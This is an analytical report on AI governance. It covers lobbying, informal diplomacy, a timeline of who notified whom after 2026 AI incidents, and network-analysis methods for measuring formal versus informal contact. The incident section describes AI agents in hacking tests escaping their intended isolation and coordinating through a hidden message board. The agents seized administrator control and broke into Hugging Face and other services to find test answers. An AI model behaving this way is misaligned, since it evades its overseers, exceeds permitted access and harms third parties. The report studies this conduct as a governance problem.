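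Companies also use their contacts with the officials who regulate them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI led to a public dispute about such contacts. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The European Commission also invited the developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs.

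Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access. They said civil society groups were limited to large online meetings, where it was hard to pursue a point. The campaigners relied partly on interviews with participants, so some of their claims depend on those people's memories and judgments of the process.

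When the Commission set up the process, it justified the workshops by saying that developers were the main addressees of the Code and that the other participants would receive minutes. Workshops with an announced purpose, invited members and minutes are formal, so the campaigners' main complaint was about unequal treatment within the official procedure. Contact outside the procedure is harder to assess. The Commission publishes a record of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, but the record can't show whether a conversation changed a draft. More convincing evidence of influence would be a private request followed by a matching change that nobody had asked for in public.

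There is a good argument for listening to developers first, because they know which tests are workable. But they can also describe an inconvenient rule as unworkable, and the people best able to contradict them may not be present. Access also did not secure every company's agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the finished Code, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

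### Unofficial diplomacy

Experts from different countries sometimes meet without representing their governments, a practice diplomats call track-two diplomacy. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed participants, though Salman Shaikh, whose mediation group arranged the talks, discussed them openly.

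The International Dialogues on AI Safety are less secretive. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The participants signed as individuals, so the statement committed no government or company. Still, it showed that senior scientists from China and the West could agree on specific dangers while official talks were making little progress.

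In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues make a general case for informal diplomacy, which they define as flexible cooperation that includes people outside government and aims to build trust and dialogue. They argue that formal negotiations are slow and that governments lack much of the technical knowledge companies have. They still consider binding rules necessary, but argue that informal talks can help participants agree on what the risks are before their governments are ready to accept such rules.

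The project surveyed and interviewed experts, with a focus on Latin America. It concluded that cooperation is most feasible on training, incident reporting and a shared classification of risks, because participants needn't reveal sensitive technical details. It also recommended that companies send people who build models to dialogues and rely less on policy staff. These conclusions are informed opinion about what might work, and they can't show that a dialogue has prevented an accident or delivered a warning.

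An opinion piece in Diplomatic Courier claims that informal and non-governmental networks often detect threats before official bodies do. Its examples are the Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors malicious activity online, and Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware. Both are established organisations with staff and published methods, so their successes are better evidence for the value of independence from government than for the value of informality. The article offers no data, and it wrongly states, in December 2025, that the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act, which was adopted in 2024.

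Ebner and colleagues take the objections to informal diplomacy seriously, starting with capture, in which companies steer public decisions towards their own interests. The experts they surveyed ranked companies lowest of the groups involved in governance, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency and accountability. The project also warns against relying on voluntary restraint. Anthropic kept its limits on military use, for example, but this protection depended on one private company, which could have decided otherwise.

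Another objection is that private dialogues exclude many charities and universities, especially in poorer countries. These groups can't afford to attend meetings or hire technical staff, and the organisers have no duty to invite them. Ebner and colleagues favour open selection of experts, dedicated funding and a duty to respond to contributions. These measures would make talks fairer but also more formal. Open selection takes months, and a Chinese scientist who would speak frankly at a private dinner may say much less if the organisers have to publish a reply.

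Private talks also depend on the participants' memories. If a Chinese professor and an American researcher agreed in Geneva to warn each other about a dangerous test result, and nobody took minutes, it would be hard to establish later whether one of them had broken the agreement.

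## Who told whom in the incidents of 2026

Private talks rarely leave a record, but companies included many dates in their public accounts of the 2026 AI incidents. Readers can use these dates to work out who learned of a breach from whom and how long the news took to reach them. A contact counts as unknown if the published record doesn't show whether it was formal or informal.

### The breach of Hugging Face

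In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to computers on OpenAI's research network. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

#### Warnings inside OpenAI

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of these notes and some forbidden use of the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

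On 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and then blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another flaw and were on the internet again.

JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within about a day because there is an established custom of reporting flaws to the software's maker. There was no obvious recipient for news that agents were cooperating, even inside OpenAI. The company admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

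*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had also raised concerns informally, emailing top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The newspaper saw the emails, but the claim that executives added no security measures comes from the employees. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they don't prove that anyone foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. If the employees' account is right, though, executives received a private warning about monitoring and didn't act on it.

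#### The first contact between the companies

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI made the first contact on 17 July, but only as a customer asking Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network. On 20 July, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again.

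Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, because its attacker had taken them. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account on the outside service. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

| Date (2026) | From and to | What the message contained | Kind of contact |
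|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI to JFrog | A flaw in Artifactory | Informal, following a professional custom |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face to law enforcement | A report of the intrusion | Formal |
| 16 July | Hugging Face to the public | An attack by an unidentified agent | Publication |
| 17 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | A customer's question about its own data | Informal |
| 20 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | Credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected | Informal |
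| 20 July | Hugging Face to OpenAI | Matching credentials, server name and account | Informal |
| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI to the European Commission | Notice of the incident | Unknown, since lawyers disagree on whether the law required it |
| 21 July | OpenAI to the public | Its models' responsibility | Publication |
| By 29 July | OpenAI to METR and Redwood Research | A request for an outside assessment | Formal |
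| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood to the public | Two reports | Publication |

OpenAI is the source for most of this sequence, and it has an interest in appearing prompt. However, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf agreed on the main point, that OpenAI had reached out to take responsibility.

The conversation on 20 July is good evidence that informal contact can explain an incident quickly. OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had collected, and Hugging Face knew which ones its attacker had stolen. They had their answer the same day they compared this information. A formal exchange between lawyers might have reached the same result, but it would hardly have been faster.

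OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents too late for the warning to be useful, nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended. Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then. The companies might have identified the attacker three days earlier if Hugging Face had mentioned the server name when OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July. But it isn't public when Hugging Face found that name, or whether the person who answered a customer's question knew about it.

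The two companies then investigated jointly, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. Straight Arrow reports that during the attack Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for its defence because safeguards stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models from analysing the problem.

#### Other services and the authorities

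On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that during the incident its agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and a few more during other tests. The agents had found the login details exposed on the internet. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of the services directly, but it gave no dates, and its technical report identifies one of the services only as "Organization 1". Outsiders therefore can't check how long these companies waited to be told.

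European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of its incident, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. If the officials are right, OpenAI contacted the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to the attack.

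It is debatable whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach. A research prototype that OpenAI never released did most of the hacking, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover such a model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

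In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relayed a Euronews report that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary information insufficient and had asked both companies for much more, including details of their security and of outside evaluations. It isn't public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions. In either case, the Commission was using its legal powers to seek details about a breach it had learned of quickly, through contacts that may have been voluntary.

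California's law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen that law. The company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such an amendment would require monitoring for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the proposal serves the company's interests as well as the public's.

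#### The investigations

The public attribution named the attacker but left much unexplained. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives publicly asked OpenAI for more information within days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that he also called on the company to share complete records with independent researchers and to give $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Although he had direct access to OpenAI's executives, he made these demands on social media, where the public could see whether OpenAI met them.

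OpenAI presented some findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the attribution. On the same day as the report, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

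Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack, but not the on-call staff's decision in June to let the test continue, or anything OpenAI did between Hugging Face's announcement and its own. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents told each other, but mostly has to rely on OpenAI for what its employees told each other and when they told anyone else.

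Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed warnings only because OpenAI had published them. OpenAI's account also concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have left those passages out, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI omitted other information.

### A wiki, a software library and a health portal

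In three other cases involving OpenAI, the authorities heard late, or the date on which they heard is uncertain.

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The researchers discovered the activity themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had caught it.

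The Commission confirmed on 7 September, 67 days after the agents' last activity, that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Regnier refused to say when the Commission received it, so it is not known whether OpenAI reported the case before or after the news became public. He stressed that such reports have to be precise about the measures a company intends to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. This contact was formal, and a written report at least gives officials something to check.

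Officials had no such document in another case, which involved RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The lack of a report matters because it is harder to hold a company to what its staff said in conversation than to what it put in a report.

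The longest documented delay before a government learned of an incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed on 6 October.

The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened and 26 days before the hearing. OpenAI became aware of it at some point in August, so the company took 44 to 74 days to find out, and the government found out 10 to 40 days after that. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first, which was the longer of the two even if OpenAI found out on 1 August.

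After the wiki story broke, OpenAI explained its handling of such cases by saying that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, evaluation or use, and that OpenAI was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to PYMNTS. A company can fairly hesitate over what to publish when there is no standard, but that is a poor reason not to phone a government whose health portal the company's agents have entered, because a first call doesn't need a standard format.

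### Breaches during other developers' tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's attribution, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models were supposed to run in closed environments, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face incident.

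If so, a public announcement of one developer's incident did warn another developer. A private tip could still have come earlier, through the Frontier Model Forum or between acquaintances. But OpenAI identified its agents only on 20 July, which left about a day for a private warning to arrive before the public one.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused it in January, at least six months before the company knew of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents. It says it has notified everyone affected.

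The January case counts in favour of outside evaluators. Anthropic's staff found the breach while preparing material for METR to read. Obliging a company to hand over its records can therefore improve detection even before the evaluator reads them.

Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. Whether and when they told the victims must be treated as unknown, though those dates would matter most for comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

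#### Shared contractors

Outside organisations run some of the tests on developers' models. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability for several developers, and UK AISI also tests models from several companies. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described other incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that either organisation caused any of those other incidents.

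A shared contractor could be the fastest way for a warning to pass between rival developers. If a contractor runs the same test environment for three developers and discovers that a faulty setting has given one client's agents internet access, it can check the other two environments the same day and tell both clients to stop their tests. It doesn't have to name the first client or reveal anything about its model. A single engineer can do this without waiting for a consortium to meet.

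The same arrangement can also spread a fault. A contractor that copies one faulty setting into three environments exposes three developers at once, and developers who each rely on the contractor's checks may never examine the setting themselves. The contractor also has a reason not to tell them, since the fault may be its own and it could lose their business. Even if it wants to tell them, confidentiality clauses might make it wait for a lawyer's approval.

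Establishing whether Irregular passed on such warnings in 2026 would require knowing when it discovered each problem and when it told each client. Without those dates, both the timing and the nature of its contacts with clients are unknown. Similar accidents at several companies do not show that their shared contractor failed to warn them, because the accidents may have had different causes and some may have happened before anyone knew of the danger.

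### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on a new theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography that unreleased Claude models had found, and independent experts assessed the discovery the same day. Lattice-based cryptography relies on mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. The new attack could outperform older attacks only on problems far larger than those the standards use, so it threatens no system today.

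The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its initial assessment the same day and largely agreed. It called the number of quantum operations needed to break current encryption this way "galactic", according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). It also warned that researchers would probably improve the attack. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group, like the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption and to design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

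#### Who convened it, and how fast

The group has 21 members from universities and companies, including Stanford's Dan Boneh and MIT's Yael Tauman Kalai. Nobody has said publicly who convened it. Its website appeared on 28 and 29 November, a day or two before Anthropic's papers, and the group didn't explain what had prompted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026).

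Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site on 29 November. He then wrote that it was "not an Anthropic group", as The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported. His denial is plausible, since the members serve in a personal capacity and have their own reputations to protect. However, Anthropic had shared its findings with several of them before the launch.

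The private sharing took place on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The group produced its assessment at most two days after the website appeared and 14 days after the first private contact. The longer figure is fairer because some members had probably been reading the mathematics during that time. Two weeks is still quick, given that METR and Redwood published their analysis more than six weeks after OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face.

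The group has no evident authority. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) notes that at launch, its website didn't explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal powers. The group's members are named, and its stated purpose is to advise on disclosing a break in encryption, telling those affected and planning for resilience. Without published procedures or an outside mandate, it is closer to an unchartered working group than to a formal body.

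#### Why it worked, and what it couldn't do

Cryptographers had practice with this kind of disclosure. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and informed NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. The designers later withdrew the scheme. Anthropic did not have to work out whom to tell, because every proposed standard has named designers and a public forum.

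The subject also made the task easier, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to Anthropic's computers, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct what its agents had done. Anthropic had done nothing wrong by finding a weakness in someone else's mathematics, and the discovery was good for its reputation. It therefore had much more reason to seek out 21 famous critics than a developer whose agent has broken into a company would have.

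Private notice had a drawback. By the last days of November, rumours were circulating that AI companies had broken much of the world's encryption. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had written that he knew of a coming breakthrough, and Weis's link had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic. It isn't known whether anyone who had received the papers early started the rumours. A dated public notice that an assessment was coming might have calmed people, or might equally have fed the speculation.

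Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography that currently protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. Both companies now plan to move their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

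The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This is sensible if the dates would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether "promptly" is accurate. The companies mention no notice to any other government, although other countries use the same internet. They also don't mention the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members may have taken part privately. The published evidence shows only that the group can assess results that are safe to publish, which is the easier half of its stated purpose.

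### The cases against the four tasks

Published timelines can establish that one event came before another, but several inferences from them would be unsafe.

When a company became "aware" of an incident depends on whose knowledge counts. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in May, yet the company dates its discovery of the Hugging Face attack to July. The company could honestly give either date, but a delay measured from July will look much shorter.

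Someone may have called with a warning even where none is recorded. The delays above also can't be taken as an industry average, because they come only from incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed.

Finally, an earlier call would have limited the damage only if the recipient could have acted on it. If OpenAI had called on 11 July, Hugging Face could have blocked the attack while it was in progress, but by 20 July it could only learn who had carried it out.

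| Case | Notifying others | Explaining what happened | Setting common rules | Acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim noticed first; OpenAI told it seven days after the attack ended | Private exchange identified the attacker in a day; full reports took five more weeks | OpenAI asked California to widen its law | Joint investigation with Hugging Face; repairs with JFrog |
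| German wiki | OpenAI sent the EU a formal report on an undisclosed date | Outside researchers did most of it | OpenAI pointed to the lack of a disclosure standard | None known |
| RubyGems | Contact with the EU, but no formal report | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | 84 days from access to the government's learning of it | A hearing 26 days later | None known | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic told the EU before publication; victims on unknown dates | Anthropic's own searches, and transcripts for METR | None known | Unknown |
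| Meta's and Google's tests | Unknown | Disclosure by the companies | None known | Unknown |
| Lattice cryptography | Several experts had two weeks' private notice | Independent assessment on the day of publication | Non-binding advice on encryption | None needed yet |
| Other cryptographic weaknesses | The US government heard "promptly", on undisclosed dates | The companies are withholding their methods | Both companies back the government's call for a faster change of standards | The companies and the US government coordinated disclosure |

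## How network analysis measures the gap

To find out whether formal arrangements match actual contact across a governance network, researchers map the same actors twice. The formal network shows the ties that come from memberships, agreements and laws. The informal network shows who contacts whom, whether or not they also have a formal tie, so some ties can appear on both maps.

### Drawing the formal network

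Some formal ties can be taken directly from a list of members or signed agreements. Two companies get a tie if both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and CAISI gets one with Anthropic because the two signed a memorandum. Finding the ties in laws takes more work, because laws describe duties in sentences. Political scientists turn those sentences into a Network of Prescribed Interactions, a map of the contacts that formal rules require. *How Do Institutions Address Collective-Action Problems?* (Olivier, 2019) uses such maps to compare the arrangements that supply New York City and Boston with drinking water.

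To build a network from written rules, a researcher breaks each rule into parts: who acts, whether that actor must, may or must not do so, what the action is, who receives it, and under what conditions. *Automating the Analysis of Institutional Design in International Agreements* (Wróblewska, Pieliński and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage, under which each member state may submit a request for financial assistance to a committee once a year. The state acts and the committee receives the request, so the network has a tie from the state to the committee.

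The same method works on California's SB 53. Developers covered by the law must report certain incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so each has a tie to that office. The Office must also send annual summaries to the state legislature and the governor, which ties it to both but adds no tie to the developers, even if every developer reads the summaries. The definition of "catastrophic risk" adds no tie because it imposes no duty on anyone. Wróblewska and colleagues are automating parts of this coding, though experts still do some of it by hand.

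*Prescribed by law and therefore realized?* (Herzog, Ingold and Schlager, 2021) used the method to study water quality in Germany's Ruhr basin, where the state's water law produced 57 ties among 50 types of actor. The study separated three kinds of rule: information rules, about who tells whom; aggregation rules, which require several actors to decide or act together; and choice rules, about what an actor must, may or must not do. The distinction would also be useful for frontier AI. Incident-reporting duties are information rules, so a map that separated the three kinds would show that these duties connect developers and regulators for warnings but not necessarily for joint action.

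### Drawing the informal network

Researchers can learn about actual contact from surveys, interviews or message records. *Evaluating Networks Using PARTNER* (Varda and Sprong, 2020) describes a survey tool that groups in more than 4,000 communities have used. The organiser decides which organisations belong to the network and chooses a contact in each. Every contact then sees the full list, picks the organisations that theirs works with, and says how often they work together, from once a year to every day. Other questions cover trust, such as how reliable each partner is. Varda and Sprong, who work on the tool, report an average response rate of 65% to 75%.

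How often two people talk would be a poor measure of whether they would warn each other about an AI incident, because they may need to make such a call only once in five years. A survey of frontier AI should ask about each of the four tasks separately. For warnings, it could ask whom a safety team would phone first if its AI agent had entered another company's servers, and whom it phoned the last time something similar happened. The second answer is better evidence, because people may overestimate how readily they would call.

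Interviews can reveal what two people discussed and why they trusted each other, but they take too long to cover every pair in a large network. Message records have exact dates and don't depend on memory, but they omit phone calls and conversations over lunch, and few companies would give them to a researcher.

### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose a governance network has seven actors: developers A, B and C, a regulator R, an evaluator E, a university group U, and a platform V that one of A's agents attacks. The three developers belong to a consortium, and A and B also have agreements with the regulator. The formal ties are therefore AB, AC, BC, AR and BR. A survey finds seven informal ties: AB, AE, BE, AR, ER, EU and UV.

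Density is the share of possible ties that exist. With *n* actors and *m* ties,

density = 2*m* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Seven actors make 21 pairs, so the formal density is 5/21, or 0.24, and the informal density is 7/21, or 0.33. Density measures how much contact there is but not whether it follows the formal structure, since two networks can have the same density with no ties in common.

Overlap measures how far they agree. If there are *f* formal ties, *i* informal ties and *s* that appear in both networks,

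overlap = *s* / (*f* + *i* − *s*).

Only AB and AR appear in both networks, so the overlap is 2/(5 + 7 − 2), or 0.2. Two of the five formal ties (40%) are accompanied by actual contact. A low percentage here would suggest that charters and agreements aren't producing contact. Two of the seven informal ties (29%) have a formal basis, and if that percentage is low, much of the contact could end when people change jobs.

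Betweenness measures how much an actor serves as a broker. For an actor *k*,

betweenness(*k*) = the sum, over all pairs of other actors *x* and *y*, of *g*(*x*, *y*, *k*) / *g*(*x*, *y*),

where *g*(*x*, *y*) is the number of shortest paths between *x* and *y*, and *g*(*x*, *y*, *k*) is the number of those that pass through *k*. Pairs with no path between them add nothing.

The six actors other than E make 15 pairs, so E's highest possible score is 15. In the informal network, A, B and R can each reach U and V only through E, which gives E six points. B can reach R through either A or E, which adds half a point. The pairs AB, AR and UV are already in direct contact, and C has no informal ties, so E's total is 6.5.

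| | Formal network | Informal network | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Density | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Actors with no tie | E, U, V | C | None |
| E's betweenness, out of 15 | 0 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Shortest route from V to A | None | Through U and E | Through U and E |

V has no formal ties, and a warning from A can reach it only through E and U. E would still look unimportant to anyone who studied only the charters and agreements. Combining the formal and informal networks makes E more important, because C then also needs E to reach U and V. If E closed down, V couldn't reach any developer or the regulator, even using all the remaining formal and informal ties.

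### Comparing the networks with chance

Some overlap between formal and informal ties would occur by chance. If the five formal and seven informal ties in the example fell at random among the 21 pairs, they would share 5 × 7/21 ties on average, or about 1.7. The two shared ties, which give an overlap of 0.2, are therefore no evidence that formal ties encourage contact.

In the Ruhr study, Herzog and colleagues could place 23 organisations in both networks. The law prescribed 28 ties among them and a survey found 143, with 14 in common. The overlap is only 14 of 157 distinct ties, or 0.09, but chance alone would produce about eight shared ties among the 23 × 22 = 506 possible directed ties. The survey found half of the prescribed ties. (Herzog and colleagues say about a quarter, which fits 14 of the 57 ties in their larger map.) The overlap is small mainly because the organisations worked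 together far more than the law required.

This simple comparison treats every pair as equally likely to be in contact, but two people who both know a third often meet, and competitors may avoid each other. Researchers can account for such patterns with an exponential random graph model, which tests whether one pattern of ties is more common than expected by chance, given the other patterns in the model. They might include triangles (A, B and E all in contact with each other), ties between organisations of the same kind, and informal ties between pairs that also have a formal tie.

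The model estimates a coefficient for each pattern. A positive coefficient for formal ties would mean that a pair with a formal tie is more likely to be in contact than an otherwise similar pair without one. A coefficient of 0.7 would mean roughly double the odds of contact. It wouldn't show whether the formal tie or the contact came first, because people who already knew each other may have founded the consortium. Seven actors would also be far too few for a reliable estimate.

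Olivier applied these models to the rules for New York and Boston. Herzog and colleagues used a different test, which repeatedly shuffles the actors' positions to see how often chance produces an equally strong relationship. They found no statistically significant link between prescribed and reported ties, but an organisation's reputation for influence strongly predicted who worked with it.

### How the maps can mislead

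Researchers can easily overstate contact by counting every pair of members in the same body as a tie. The NIST consortium has about 280 members, so this method would add 280 × 279/2 = 39,060 ties, mostly between organisations that may never have spoken. The Frontier Model Forum's six members would add 15. The larger and looser consortium would therefore dominate the map. Researchers can avoid this by giving each pair less weight in a large body, or by counting only members of the same task group.

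Missing respondents can distort the informal network just as badly. In the Ruhr, 26 of 39 organisations answered the survey's question about collaboration. Herzog and colleagues reported 265 ties and a density of 17.9%, but that figure counts the 13 organisations that did not answer as having named nobody. The 26 respondents could have reported at most 26 × 38 = 988 ties, and 265 is 26.8% of that.

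Missing respondents matter even more. The authority responsible for the Ruhr, in Arnsberg, didn't answer, so Herzog and colleagues used the neighbouring authority in Düsseldorf as a stand-in. Of the 28 prescribed ties in their comparison, 26 run to or from that authority. The results therefore depend heavily on whether Düsseldorf's contacts resemble Arnsberg's, and the lack of a significant link between law and contact is weaker evidence than it looks. A survey of frontier AI would have a similar problem if OpenAI declined to answer.

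Researchers can recover some missing ties by counting those that only one side reports. If E ignored the survey in the seven-actor example, A, B, R and U could still report their contact with it. If the researcher counted only ties that both sides confirmed, all four ties would disappear and E's betweenness would fall from 6.5 to zero. One-sided reports can be wrong, though, since people may exaggerate how well connected they are.

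Secret ties are harder to recover because neither side reports them. If A and V had a tie that both concealed, the true informal density would be 8/21 instead of 7/21, a small change. But E's true betweenness would be 3, less than half the measured score, and V could get a warning without E's help. Betweenness can therefore be badly wrong even when a survey finds nearly every tie. People also have the most reason to hide the contacts that researchers would find most interesting. For example, OpenAI's board and Anthropic's leaders would probably not have disclosed their November 2023 merger talks in a questionnaire at the time.

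Where researchers draw the network's boundary can also change the result. If they left V out of the example, the formal density would rise from 5/21 to 5/15 and the informal density from 7/21 to 6/15. The network would look better connected because its most isolated actor was excluded. This is a particular problem for AI incidents because nobody knows who the next victim will be. Researchers can let respondents name anyone they like, which Varda and Sprong call egocentric analysis, but this shows only the respondents' own contacts.

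The two maps may also use different names for the same actor. A law refers to "developers" or "persons concerned", while a survey lists organisations. In the Ruhr, Herzog and colleagues had to interpret "persons concerned" as including two fishing associations and an environmental group. One of the associations had no reported contact with anyone in the comparison.

Finally, mapping each organisation as a single point can hide gaps inside it. One employee of E might know the developers while another knows U. If the two never talk, a warning from A will stop inside E, even though the map shows a route. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where responders saw agents using a message board in June but the company's leaders didn't grasp what it meant. Surveys make the problem worse when one person answers for the whole organisation, because a policy director may not know whom the safety researchers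 message. Researchers could map people instead, but seven organisations with ten relevant employees each would make 2,415 pairs, and many employees would object to having their contacts recorded.

### Existing maps of AI organisations and researchers

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped the organisations that develop, supply, finance and use AI. They started with 36 providers of large models and ran automated Google searches for news of the providers' partnerships and deals in each month since November 2022. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties up to October 2026. A relationship is counted once for each month in which a document mentions it, so the number of distinct pairs of organisations is lower.

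Most of the ties are partnerships, the supply of products or services, and investments. Google has the highest betweenness, at 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Nvidia at 0.120, Microsoft at 0.115, OpenAI at 0.086 and Anthropic at 0.071. The 15 organisations with the most ties were all among the 36 that the search started from. These organisations may well be the most important, but Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking partly reflects where they looked. An evaluator such as METR could be vital for passing warnings between organisations and still rarely appear in business news.

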